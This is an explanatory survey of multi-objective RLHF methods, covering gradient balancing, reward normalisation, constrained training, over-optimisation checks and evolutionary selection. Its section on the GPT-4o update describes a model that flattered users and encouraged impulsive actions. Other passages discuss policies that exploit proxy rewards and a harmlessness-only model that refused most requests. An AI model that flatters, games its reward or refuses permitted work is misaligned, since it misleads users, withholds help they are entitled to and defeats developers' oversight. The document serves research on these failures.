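Li and colleagues adapted MGDA to RLHF as gradient-adaptive policy optimisation (GAPO). They prove that when MGDA gives every objective some weight and takes very small steps, it improves all of them at the same rate. This can hold back an objective that still has far to go when another has almost converged. GAPO therefore divides each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, before finding the shortest average. For the gradients (5, 0) and (−2, 1), dividing by length makes helpfulness improve about 2.2 times as fast as safety, matching the ratio of the gradients' lengths.

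Calculating a full gradient for each reward would take too much memory, so Li and colleagues used only the gradients of the model's last layer. They trained Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, using separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows average scores on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences about both goals.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Share of harmless answers |
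|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| GAPO (dividing by length) | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |
| GAPO (dividing by length squared) | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82% |

The model trained only for harmlessness refused most requests, an extreme case of one reward narrowing a model's behaviour. Balancing the two rewards avoided this. The same reward models supplied both the training signal and these scores, so some of the gains could be over-optimisation. Li and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-4o to judge the answers, and it rated GAPO above most of the alternatives on the two goals combined. Their main results don't measure how much the answers to a single request vary.

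*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) avoids comparing the gradients. Its method, PAMA, replaces each gradient in MGDA's calculation with the corresponding advantage, a single number. The weighted average closest to zero is then easy to find. It is the smallest advantage if all are positive, and zero if any is zero or if their signs differ. PAMA also sets negative advantages to zero, so training never directly lowers the probability of a bad answer.

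Applied to one answer at a time, this rule reinforces only answers that are better than average on every reward. In the risky-request example, the full instructions and the refusal each score 0 on one goal, so the rule would never reinforce either if the policy's average on each goal is above zero. It would reinforce the partial answer whenever both averages are below 0.45. The rule therefore favours compromises over specialised answers. Dropping negative advantages may also reduce variety, since Jin and colleagues found that negative updates help keep entropy up.

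He and Maghsudi tested PAMA on models with 125 million to seven billion parameters, using three pairs of goals: positive and long film reviews, funny and long answers, and harmless and long answers. PAMA achieved higher or more stable rewards than a fixed weighted sum and an approximate version of MGDA. In the humour experiment, the weighted sum raised length but barely improved humour, while the approximate MGDA lowered both rewards. The main experiments report reward curves rather than output diversity. All three pairs reward length for its own sake, so a higher score does not mean that people would prefer the answers.

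### One model for many preferences

A developer who wants to offer several trade-offs can train a separate model for each set of reward weights, but this takes a lot of compute. Rewarded soups, a method from Ramé and colleagues (2023), needs only one model per reward. The developer averages the models' parameters, giving more weight to the models trained on the rewards a user values more.

Li and colleagues compared rewarded soups with training on weighted rewards and with P-GAPO, a version of GAPO that accepts preference weights. Both dominated rewarded soups across the whole range of trade-offs. P-GAPO did better than weighted rewards in most cases when the preferences were fairly balanced, with 40% or 60% of the weight on helpfulness. Weighted rewards did slightly better when the preference was strong, with 80% of the weight on one goal.

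A preference-conditioned policy instead takes the weights as part of its input. Mahapatra and Rajan describe a version by Navon and colleagues (2021) in which one network, called a hypernetwork, generates the parameters of another for any given preferences. They note that the resulting model is not guaranteed to follow those preferences. He and Maghsudi mention a language-model version called MOC, which trains one model to respond according to preferences the user specifies.

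Such a policy can produce varied answers across users and still give each user the same answer every time. In the risky-request example, at β = 0.01, a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness produces full instructions almost every time, and a weight of 0.4 produces refusals. The partial answer remains rare at every weight if the policy matches the optimum for a weighted sum. If half the users choose each weight, the total entropy is about 1 bit, but the entropy for any one user is close to zero. Researchers testing these policies for diversity therefore need to sample repeatedly at fixed weights as well as vary the weights.

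### An added reward that weakened a safeguard

A weighted sum also allows a new reward to undo the effect of an old one. One example is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

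OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that its models are trained on many reward signals, whose relative weights shape the final behaviour. The update it discusses added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

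OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented numbers show how such a reversal can happen. Suppose the primary reward is 0.3 higher for an honest answer than for a flattering one, and the user-feedback reward is 0.5 higher for the flattering answer. If feedback has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the honest answer's combined reward is higher by 0.3 − 0.8w. With β = 0.02 and equal reference probabilities, the honest answer is 20 times as likely as the flattering one when w is 0.3, but the flattering answer is 20 times as likely when w is 0.45.

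OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test specifically for sycophancy, so it gave more weight to the positive results and released the update. The users' ratings were poor evidence that the new reward was safe, because the reward trained the model to get that same kind of feedback.

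This account is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company did not report an experiment that removed one change at a time. It supports the claim that the combined changes weakened a safeguard, but it doesn't establish how much the feedback reward contributed. OpenAI also acknowledged in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that a single default personality cannot suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Correcting the reward weights would not solve that problem, because the model would still have one default personality.

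### How normalisation changes the trade-off

The effective weights of the rewards in training may differ from those the developer chose. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in GRPO, which normally adds up the rewards for each answer, then subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation.

Suppose the model writes two answers per question, and each answer gets two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If one answer's rewards total 0 and the other's total 1, their advantages, computed with the sample standard deviation, are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer gets a 1 on both rewards, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a total of 1 and a total of 2.

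Group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO) normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. When one of two answers earns no reward, the other now has an advantage of 0.71 if it earns one reward and 1.41 if it earns both. Finally, GDPO rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that adding rewards does not make the updates larger.

Normalising each reward separately also changes which answers training favours within a group. Suppose two of four answers meet only the first goal, one meets only the second, and one meets neither. GRPO gives the three answers that meet a goal the same advantage, 0.50. Before the final rescaling, GDPO gives 0.37 to each answer that meets the first goal and 0.63 to the one that meets the second, because fewer answers in the group meet the second goal. This could help preserve answers that serve a goal few others meet. But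 different answers with identical rewards still get identical advantages, so GDPO does not protect variety between them.

*BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that GRPO cannot distinguish answers with equal weighted totals, however different their separate rewards are. Any weighted sum has this limitation, whereas the missing difference between totals of 1 and 2 comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to convert music into programs, points out that adding rewards before this division can also let a widely varying reward dominate the total, even when the developer gives the other rewards substantial weight.

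GDPO does not remove every such loss of information. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of three answers meet only one goal and the third meets only the other. Each reward's normalised values are non-zero, but with equal weights they cancel exactly when added, because each answer earns exactly one of the two rewards. GDPO's advantages are therefore all zero, as GRPO's are, although Liu and colleagues state that GDPO's are non-zero.

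In tests, GDPO usually improved on GRPO. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO did not give the same improvement, because the resulting models never produced the correct format.

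A second experiment rewarded the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-7B for correct answers to mathematics problems and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length limit was much easier to satisfy, and training optimised for it first. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME 2024 by at most 1.3 percentage points, while lowering it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

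Part of the reason is that, without a KL penalty, any positive weight on brevity makes a short answer score higher than an equally correct long one. Halving that weight can change the optimal policy only when a shorter answer is less likely to be correct.

Liu and colleagues had more success when they changed the reward itself, so that only correct answers could earn the length reward. The table shows the results on AIME 2024.

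| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the original length reward, both methods made answers shorter but less accurate. With the conditional reward, GDPO improved accuracy and still removed most of the overlong answers. Like Kim and Seo's multiplied rewards, the conditional reward prevents success on an easy goal from making up for failure on a harder one. The accuracy figures are averages over 16 attempts per problem, so they do not measure whether the model's correct solutions became more alike.

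## Limits on each reward: constraints, stopping points and held-out checks

With fixed weights, a higher score on any reward always raises the total, however high that reward already is. Constrained training instead maximises one quantity while keeping the others above or below set thresholds. For example, a developer could maximise helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit, or keep the model as close as possible to the reference model while requiring a minimum average for every reward.

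### The closest policy that meets the targets

Staying close to the reference model while meeting minimum rewards has an exact solution. Suppose each reward r_i must average at least θ_i. Among all policies that meet these targets, the developer wants the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. The Lagrangian method combines the goal and the targets in one expression, in which a multiplier μ_i, which cannot be negative, sets the weight of each target:

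−Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + Σ μ_i (Σ π(y)r_i(y) − θ_i)

Maximising this by the same steps as for the KL-penalised objective gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(Σ μ_i r_i(y)) / Z

This has the same form as the optimum for a weighted sum with a KL penalty, with μ_i in place of w_i/β. The developer chooses w_i and β before training, but the targets determine the multipliers μ_i. If the policy exceeds a target without being optimised for that reward, the reward's multiplier is zero.

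Suppose the reference model gives four outputs equally often, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, so the average reward before training is 0.6. The table compares several targets with ordinary reward maximisation, for which μ equals 1/β.

| Objective | μ | Probabilities of the four outputs | Chance that two outputs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 0.6 | 0 | 0.25 each | 0.75 |
| Average of at least 0.8 | 1.65 | 0.40, 0.34, 0.18, 0.08 | 0.68 |
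| Average of at least 0.95 | 6.1 | 0.63, 0.34, 0.03, 0.001 | 0.49 |
| Average of at least 0.99 | 22 | 0.90, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Maximum reward with β = 0.02 | 50 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.01 |

With a target of 0.8, the pressure towards reward stops growing once the average reaches 0.8, and the policy keeps most of its variety. A KL penalty with β = 0.61 would produce the same policy, but the developer would have to find that value by trial, and it would no longer be right if the scale of the reward changed. If every reward and the target are doubled, μ halves and the constrained policy stays the same, whereas keeping β fixed would make the policy narrower.

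A threshold preserves variety only if it is set far enough below the maximum reward. As the target approaches 1.0, the policy concentrates on the best output, as it does when β is small. Outputs with equal rewards again keep the reference model's proportions, so a constraint cannot make a rare method more common relative to an equally good common one. But the constraint can reduce the narrowing that gradient updates cause among equal answers. The KL term pulls their ratio back towards its original value, and this pull is about 30 times as strong relative to the reward at μ = 1.65 as at β = 0.02.

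### How the multipliers change

Developers do not know the right multipliers in advance, so training adjusts them along with the policy. A simple rule is

new μ_i = old μ_i + η × (θ_i − current average of r_i)

with negative results replaced by zero. The step size η controls the speed of the change. In the four-output example with a target of 0.8 and η = 1, the first update raises μ from 0 to 0.2. The multiplier keeps rising while the average is below 0.8 and falls if the average goes above it. For a limit on a cost, the signs are reversed, so the multiplier rises while the cost is too high.

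Adjusting the policy and the multiplier at the same time can make training unstable. In the earlier example of a risky request, full instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and a refusal scores 0 and 1. Suppose the developer wants as much helpfulness as possible with an average safety of at least 0.3, and uses no KL penalty. The best policy gives full instructions 70% of the time and refuses 30% of the time. But for a given multiplier μ, full instructions add 1 to the combined score and a refusal adds μ, so the highest-scoring policy is to always give full instructions when μ is below 1 and to always refuse when μ is above 1. Training can therefore swing between these two policies without settling on the best one, even if their average over time is close to 70/30.

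Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that the usual convergence results have this weakness, because they cover the average of the policies during training, not the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) claims a guarantee for the final policy under a modified update. In practice, developers also restrict how the multipliers change. Moskovitz and colleagues kept theirs within fixed bounds and used little momentum (the carrying forward of earlier updates), because a multiplier could otherwise stay high long after the model met its target. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which trains models on images as well as text, updates the logarithm of the multiplier so that the multiplier stays positive.

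Many RLHF systems already contain one such multiplier, the weight on an adaptive KL penalty. Moskovitz and colleagues explain that this weight rises when the policy is further than a chosen distance from the reference model and falls when it is closer. The penalty limits that distance, whereas a reward threshold limits how far training optimises each score.

The 70/30 example also shows that a constraint can require more than one kind of answer. Without constraints, at least one optimal policy always gives a single answer to each request, but with constraints, every optimal policy may have to mix answers. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore suggest studying constraints as a protection against collapse. As with Tchebycheff scoring of average rewards, the mixture may still lack variety within each kind of answer.

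### Finding where each reward stops being useful

Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints to stop training from over-optimising two rewards. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. The first reward was METEOR, which measures how closely a reply matches the real next line and gives credit for synonyms. The second was 1 if a classifier assigned the reply the same intent as the real line, such as asking a question or giving information, and 0 otherwise.

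Because human ratings would have been expensive, Moskovitz and colleagues used six automatic measures instead. Three measured how much wording the model's replies shared with the real ones. The researchers classed the other three as diversity measures, although one was the length of the longest reply. The other two were vocabulary size and unique three-word sequences. The evaluation score weighted the two groups equally. The researchers chose this score to produce over-optimisation they could study, not to represent human preferences.

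They first trained models on one reward at a time with PPO and no KL penalty. As each reward increased, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the reward value where the evaluation score peaks the "proxy point". They then fitted a surface to the evaluation scores as a function of both rewards and took the reward values at its highest point as a joint pair of proxy points. In the main experiments, the thresholds were 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR.

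The proxy points found jointly differed from those found separately, and using them as thresholds gave better results. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards, since raising one also tends to change the other. They did not vary the strength of the correlation, so the experiment gives stronger evidence for setting the thresholds together than for correlation alone causing the difference.

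The researchers compared ordinary PPO with four ways of using the proxy points.

| Method | Objective |
|---|---|
| PPO | Maximise a fixed weighted sum of the rewards, with an adaptive KL penalty |
| PPO-SAT | Minimise the squared distance of each reward from its proxy point, with fixed weights |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the reference model, with each reward at or above its proxy point |
| All-PPO | Maximise the weighted sum, with each reward at or below its proxy point and a limit on KL divergence |
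| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the reference model, with each reward equal to its proxy point |

In ξ-PPO, a multiplier can become negative and push a reward back down when it rises too far.

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO achieved the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end of training. Under μ-PPO, the intent reward continued to rise past its proxy point, which may explain the small difference. All-PPO kept both rewards below their limits but performed worse. The researchers blame instability, because its objective pushes the same rewards up while the constraints hold them down.

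The comparison was fair to PPO, because Moskovitz and colleagues chose its fixed weights from ten trial runs, the same number they had used to find the proxy points. When they trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long as planned, ξ-PPO's score was more stable. Fixed weights that work well for one length of training may lead to over-optimisation in a longer run, whereas the proxy points remain the same.

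The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. When the researchers lowered them by 10%, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value, because training stopped optimising the rewards too early. When they raised the thresholds by 10%, training gave too little weight to the KL term and pushed both rewards past their useful range.

Finding proxy points through separate runs takes a lot of training, so Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for thresholds within a single run. They used the Nelder–Mead method with three candidate pairs of thresholds. The model trains towards each pair, and the method repeatedly replaces whichever pair scores worst in evaluation with a new one based on the others. This took 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten exploratory runs and a final one, and still performed well. However, only a small range of threshold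 pairs was achievable, so one of the initial pairs could have been good by chance. Some searches also settled on a pair that was better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

All these methods need access to the evaluation score or, in a real application, to human ratings. The experiment used the same score to choose the thresholds and to judge the results, so it shows that thresholds can improve a known measure, which may not match what people want. Half of that measure came from the diversity group, so a higher score could reflect wording closer to the real replies, more varied vocabulary or longer replies. The experiment is weak evidence that reward thresholds preserve variety when the evaluation doesn't measure variety.

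### A test with a learned reward model

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested ξ-PPO on Alpaca-7B, using a learned proxy reward model with between 0.8 and 2.7 billion parameters and a gold model with eight billion. They ran PPO several times to find the proxy reward at which the gold score began to fall, then used the most cautious value as the threshold.

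ξ-PPO kept the proxy reward near the threshold, but the gold reward continued to change. The length of the model's answers also varied unpredictably during training. Dai, Chen and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not reveal when over-optimisation begins.

This can happen because different policies can have the same average proxy reward. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that poor answers have a proxy reward of 0 and a true quality of 0, good answers have 1 and 1, and exploiting answers have 2 and −1. A policy that always gives good answers averages 1 on both measures. A policy that gives poor and exploiting answers equally often also has an average proxy reward of 1, but its average true quality is −0.5.

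Of the policies that reach the threshold, only one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model, so a run that had found it would stop changing. The gold reward kept drifting, which suggests that training had not settled and fits the researchers' remark that the Lagrangian approach brings instability. They had changed how the original method bounds its multiplier because their runs had fewer steps, and they were comparing this modified version with their own method. They also used only one reward, so the test does not show how well constraints balance several.

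Their own method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), limits which answers the model explores. It assigns a low value to any token that would be very unlikely at that point in the reward model's training data. In three repeated runs of ordinary PPO, the proxy and gold models ranked answers the same way in 72–76% of comparisons when the answers had no such tokens, but in only 58–62% when they did. BSPO reached the highest gold reward in the main tests, and its gold reward kept rising along with the proxy reward. Restricting training to answers that the reward model can score reliably therefore worked better here than capping the reward.

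### Limits on harmful answers

Developers also use constraints to limit harm, setting the threshold by what they require rather than by an estimate of where a proxy fails. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare answers for helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so that raters did not have to weigh one against the other. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons, along with labels for 14 categories of harm. The cost model gives harmful answers positive scores and safe ones negative scores. They then trained the language model to maximise average reward while keeping average cost below a limit.

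The team first applied the constraint to every answer, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they applied it to the average instead. Safe answers can then offset dangerous ones. If nine answers each have a harm score of −1 and a tenth scores 6, the average is −0.3, which satisfies a limit of zero.

Dai, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B in three rounds, collecting new preferences each time. From the second round, they also added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. Human evaluators judged the final model significantly more helpful and more harmless than the original. The team reports that the adaptive multiplier balanced the two goals better than a fixed weight. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint.

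Setting a threshold still means choosing a trade-off, much as setting a weight does. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same kind of constraint to DPO. During training, the multiplier rose while the model's cost was above the threshold, then fell once the cost dropped below it. When the researchers loosened the threshold, helpfulness increased and harmlessness decreased. They picked the final threshold because it gave a good balance between the two.

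A threshold is easier to interpret when it refers to a rate. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, assign 1 to an output that breaks a rule and 0 to one that does not, so a threshold of 0.01 on the average allows violations in 1% of outputs. Safe outputs can no longer offset a severe violation by scoring especially well, but minor and severe violations count equally.

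Girgis and colleagues also adapted constraints to GRPO, where normalisation can weaken a constraint. If GRPO combines the reward and the costs before normalising, violations of a rarely broken rule vary little within a group and so have little influence on the update. Suppose eight of 16 answers are correct and one breaks a rule. The standard deviations are 0.50 for correctness and 0.24 for violations, so with equal multipliers the constraint has about half the influence of the reward. Constrained GRPO normalises each part separately and then applies the multipliers, as GDPO does with fixed weights, so equal multipliers give both parts equal influence. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that this changes the original objective, but the multipliers still respond to the actual rate of violations.

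The paper also states that, under the combined method, changing one multiplier alters the balance between the reward and the other constraints. Dividing by the shared standard deviation cannot cause this within a single group, because it scales every part equally. It can do so over a whole batch, because changing the multiplier affects some groups' standard deviations more than others' and so alters how much each group counts. In tests on a grid game, simulated driving and mathematical reasoning, Constrained GRPO met its constraints more reliably than the alternatives, with equal or better task performance.

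In the doctoral thesis *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) warns that Lagrangian methods often oscillate or satisfy their constraints poorly. The thesis presents MOPO, an alternative for language models that maximises one preference objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. MOPO replaces gradual policy updates with exact formulas at each iteration, and Agnihotri reports that it scales to models with several billion parameters.

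None of these safety constraints directly rewards variety. A policy that always gives the same harmless answer can satisfy a limit on harm as easily as one that gives many different harmless answers. A developer could instead set a minimum level of diversity. Jin and colleagues used an entropy bonus whose weight rose whenever entropy was below its starting level, which works much like a multiplier on such a constraint.

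### Early stopping and checkpoint selection

A held-out check measures the model on something the training reward does not include, without changing the training objective. The developer runs it on checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. Early stopping ends the run when the held-out measure starts to fall. Checkpoint selection compares the saved versions after training and keeps the best one that passes every check.

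Yue and colleagues' results on Omni-MATH show how a second measure can change which checkpoint a developer selects. A developer who selected on first-attempt accuracy alone would keep the checkpoint at step 450. One who also rejected any checkpoint more than one point below the base model's pass@256 would select the one at step 150, where first-attempt accuracy is 3.2 points lower than at step 450 but pass@256 is 4.4 points higher.

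Early stopping has a disadvantage when there are several rewards, because it stops optimising all of them at once. Moskovitz and colleagues note that different rewards stop being useful at different values, called proxy points. If one reward reaches its proxy point after 50,000 steps and another after 100,000, any stopping time leaves the second short of its proxy point or pushes the first past its own. Separate thresholds can hold the first reward in place while the second continues to rise.

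Selecting a checkpoint also cannot produce a better model than the run contains. In a further experiment, Dai, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o instead of human judges to compare answers from different checkpoints. The PPO model won 50.8% of comparisons with the original model at step 79 but only 46.8% at step 158, although its proxy reward had kept rising. Stopping at step 79 would have avoided the decline but gained almost nothing over the original model. The BSPO model won 57.5% at step 79 and 61.5% at step 158, so changing the training method helped far more than stopping PPO early.

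Each check can detect only problems in what it measures. Pass@256 does not count distinct solutions, and a test that counts them would not detect flattery. OpenAI had no deployment test for flattery when it reviewed its GPT-4o update. Bajaj calls such gaps evaluation blindness and distinguishes failures that an existing but unused test could detect from failures that no available signal would reveal. In one case, a software error in a GRPO implementation produced incorrect gradients while the training loss fell normally. A contributor found the error only by comparing the code with a published specification.

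Some checks need no new human ratings, so a developer can run them throughout training. One is to count the tokens that are improbable under the reward model's training data. In experiments by Dai, Chen and colleagues, this count rose sharply when ordinary methods over-optimised. It could therefore help a developer decide when to pay for new ratings. It would not detect a bias already in the preference data, because answers that exploit such a bias may look typical.

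More checks make it less likely that a failure goes unnoticed, but they also increase false alarms. If each of ten independent checks wrongly rejects a good checkpoint 5% of the time, at least one of them will do so about 40% of the time.

Repeated selection also weakens a check by favouring checkpoints whose scores are raised by random error. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the developer tests each one on 400 questions. The random error in each score has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so if the errors are independent, the best checkpoint will on average appear about 4.7 points better than it is. Testing every checkpoint on the same questions makes their errors more alike, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

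Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint is best-of-n sampling applied to models instead of answers, so Gao and colleagues' formula for a noisy proxy applies. If the checkpoints' true scores vary as much as the measurement error, on average only half of the winner's apparent lead is real. The problem grows if the developer also changes the training settings in response to each result, because the process then optimises partly for the held-out measure. Moskovitz and colleagues' threshold search explicitly optimises for this measure, but it adjusts only two numbers, which limits how closely the model can fit the quirks of the evaluation. To get an unbiased estimate of the selected model's score, a developer can reserve a separate set of questions and use it only once, after the final choice.

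## Keeping many solutions: Pareto selection, archives and quality-diversity search

Checkpoint selection compares many versions of a model but keeps only one. A developer can instead keep a set of solutions, so that a good one is not lost when another scores higher. Evolutionary algorithms do this with a population of candidates, which can be prompts, computer programs or sets of model parameters. They create new candidates by changing existing ones at random (mutation) or combining two of them (crossover), then select which to keep.

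Within a single policy, the probabilities of all answers sum to 1, so making one answer more likely makes others less likely. In a population, one candidate can improve without affecting another, unless the two compete for the same place. The variety of the final set therefore depends largely on the rule for which candidates compete.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey, *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, that search without gradients works well on small problems but struggles with neural networks, which have too many parameters to explore by random changes. Researchers who apply it to language models therefore usually evolve something smaller than the whole model.

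### How NSGA-II chooses survivors

The most widely used evolutionary algorithm for several objectives is the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II), published in 2002. In each round, a population of μ candidates produces μ new ones, and the algorithm chooses μ survivors from the combined pool (Dang, Opris and Sudholt, 2024, *Illustrating the Efficiency of Popular Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms Using Runtime Analysis*).

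It first sorts the pool into layers. The first layer contains every candidate that no other candidate dominates. The second contains every candidate that is non-dominated once the first layer is removed, and so on. The algorithm then accepts whole layers in order until the next one does not fit.

Crowding distance decides which candidates survive from that last layer. For each objective, the algorithm ranks the layer's candidates by score. The two at the ends get an infinite distance, so the algorithm selects them first. Each of the others gets a value equal to the gap between the scores of its two neighbours, divided by the layer's full range on that objective. A candidate's crowding distance is the sum of these values over all objectives, and the candidates with the largest sums survive.

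The table applies this to eight invented candidates competing for four places.

| Candidate | Helpfulness | Safety | Layer | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1 | infinite |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.86 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.29 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1 | infinite |
| F | 0.70 | 0.40 | 2 | not needed |
| G | 0.40 | 0.70 | 2 | not needed |
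| H | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3 | not needed |

The first layer has five members, one too many, so NSGA-II removes B, which has the smallest crowding distance because C offers almost the same trade-off. A weighted sum with equal weights would rank B joint first with C and D, at 0.65 each, and put A and E last.

The original algorithm calculates these distances only once, which can leave gaps. With only three places, it would remove B and C, leaving no survivor with a helpfulness score between 0.50 and 0.90. A later version recalculates the distances after each removal. Removing B raises C's distance to 1.43, so this version removes D next and keeps A, C and E.

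### Why dominance alone is a weak guide

Dominance distinguishes fewer candidates as objectives are added. Suppose 100 candidates have random, independent scores on two objectives and are ranked from best to worst on the first. The candidate in place k is non-dominated only if it has the highest second score among the first k, which has probability 1/k. The expected number of non-dominated candidates is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5. Repeating the argument gives the expected number for more objectives.

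| Independent objectives | Non-dominated candidates out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 28 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 10 | 94 |

With ten objectives, dominance eliminates only about six candidates in the first round, and a mediocre candidate can survive because it is slightly better than the others on a single objective. Real objectives are rarely independent. Positive correlation between them reduces the number of non-dominated candidates, and conflict increases it.

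Dominance can also eliminate candidates that the search still needs. Dang, Opris and Sudholt prove this with an artificial problem called OneTrapZeroTrap, in which each candidate is a string of n bits. A string's first score is usually its number of 1s and its second its number of 0s, so a 20-bit string with seven 1s scores 7 and 13. The two exceptions are the string of all 0s, which scores 21 and 20 when n is 20, and the string of all 1s, which scores 20 and 21. These two dominate all the others, and the task is to find both.

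A simple algorithm called GSEMO keeps only non-dominated candidates. Once it finds one of the two best strings, that string dominates the rest of the population, so GSEMO discards them. To find the other best string, it must flip all n bits in a single mutation. This takes nⁿ attempts on average, or about 10²⁶ for 20 bits.

NSGA-II keeps dominated candidates when it has room for them. After it finds the string of all 0s, the other strings form the second layer, and crowding distance protects those with the most 1s and the most 0s, so the search can continue towards the string of all 1s in small steps. Dang, Opris and Sudholt prove that NSGA-II needs only on the order of n log n evaluations if its population holds at least four candidates and it rejects exact duplicates.

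The same three researchers made a broader claim in *Why Dominance Is Not Enough* (2025). *Why Popular MOEAs Are Popular* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of multi-objective evolutionary algorithms (MOEAs), summarises their result. On another artificial problem, any algorithm that selects by dominance alone and whose mutations treat 0s and 1s alike almost certainly takes exponential time, while three popular algorithms, NSGA-II, NSGA-III and SMS-EMOA, take quadratic time on average. Each supplements dominance with information about how the candidates are spread out: NSGA-II uses crowding distance, NSGA-III uses reference points that mark out different trade-offs, and SMS-EMOA uses hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that the population dominates.

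Li, Zhang and colleagues object that such proofs rely on specially designed problems with only two Pareto-optimal solutions, and sometimes on modified algorithms. They analysed an older benchmark, LargeFront, in which every string is Pareto-optimal and the front is exponentially large. A good approximation needs one string for each possible number of 1s in the first half, or 51 strings when n is 100. GSEMO keeps every string with a new pair of scores, so its population can fill with strings from the middle of the front. It then has little chance of mutating the few near the ends, and with high probability it needs exponential time. The popular algorithms need on the order of n² log n evaluations, though for NSGA-II the proof requires the version that recalculates crowding distances.

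Crowding distance has limits too. Li, Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that NSGA-II takes at least exponential time to find the whole Pareto front on a standard benchmark with three or more objectives. All these results concern bit strings, so they help explain why a search might need a diversity rule, but they don't predict how much one would help a language model.

### Varied scores and varied behaviour

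A well-spread Pareto front can still lack varied behaviour, because dominance and crowding distance depend only on scores. A graph-colouring puzzle from d'Aliberti and colleagues can have six valid colourings that all score 1. GSEMO would keep only one, because a new candidate replaces any existing one with the same scores. NSGA-II can keep several, but crowding distance does not favour six different colourings over near copies of one. If two language models have equal scores for helpfulness and safety but write in completely different styles, NSGA-II treats them as crowded together.

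Conversely, two models' scores could be far apart even if the models give the same advice on every request and differ only in how often they add a safety warning.

Hypervolume has the same weakness, although Chen, Lin and colleagues' survey describes it as a measure of both quality and diversity. The diversity it measures is in how models trade off the objectives, not in how they otherwise behave. Suppose two models score (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), with higher scores better and (0, 0) as the reference point. Together they dominate an area of 0.75. Adding a third model with the same scores as the first leaves that area unchanged, however differently the third model behaves.

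### Rewarding new behaviour: novelty search and MAP-Elites

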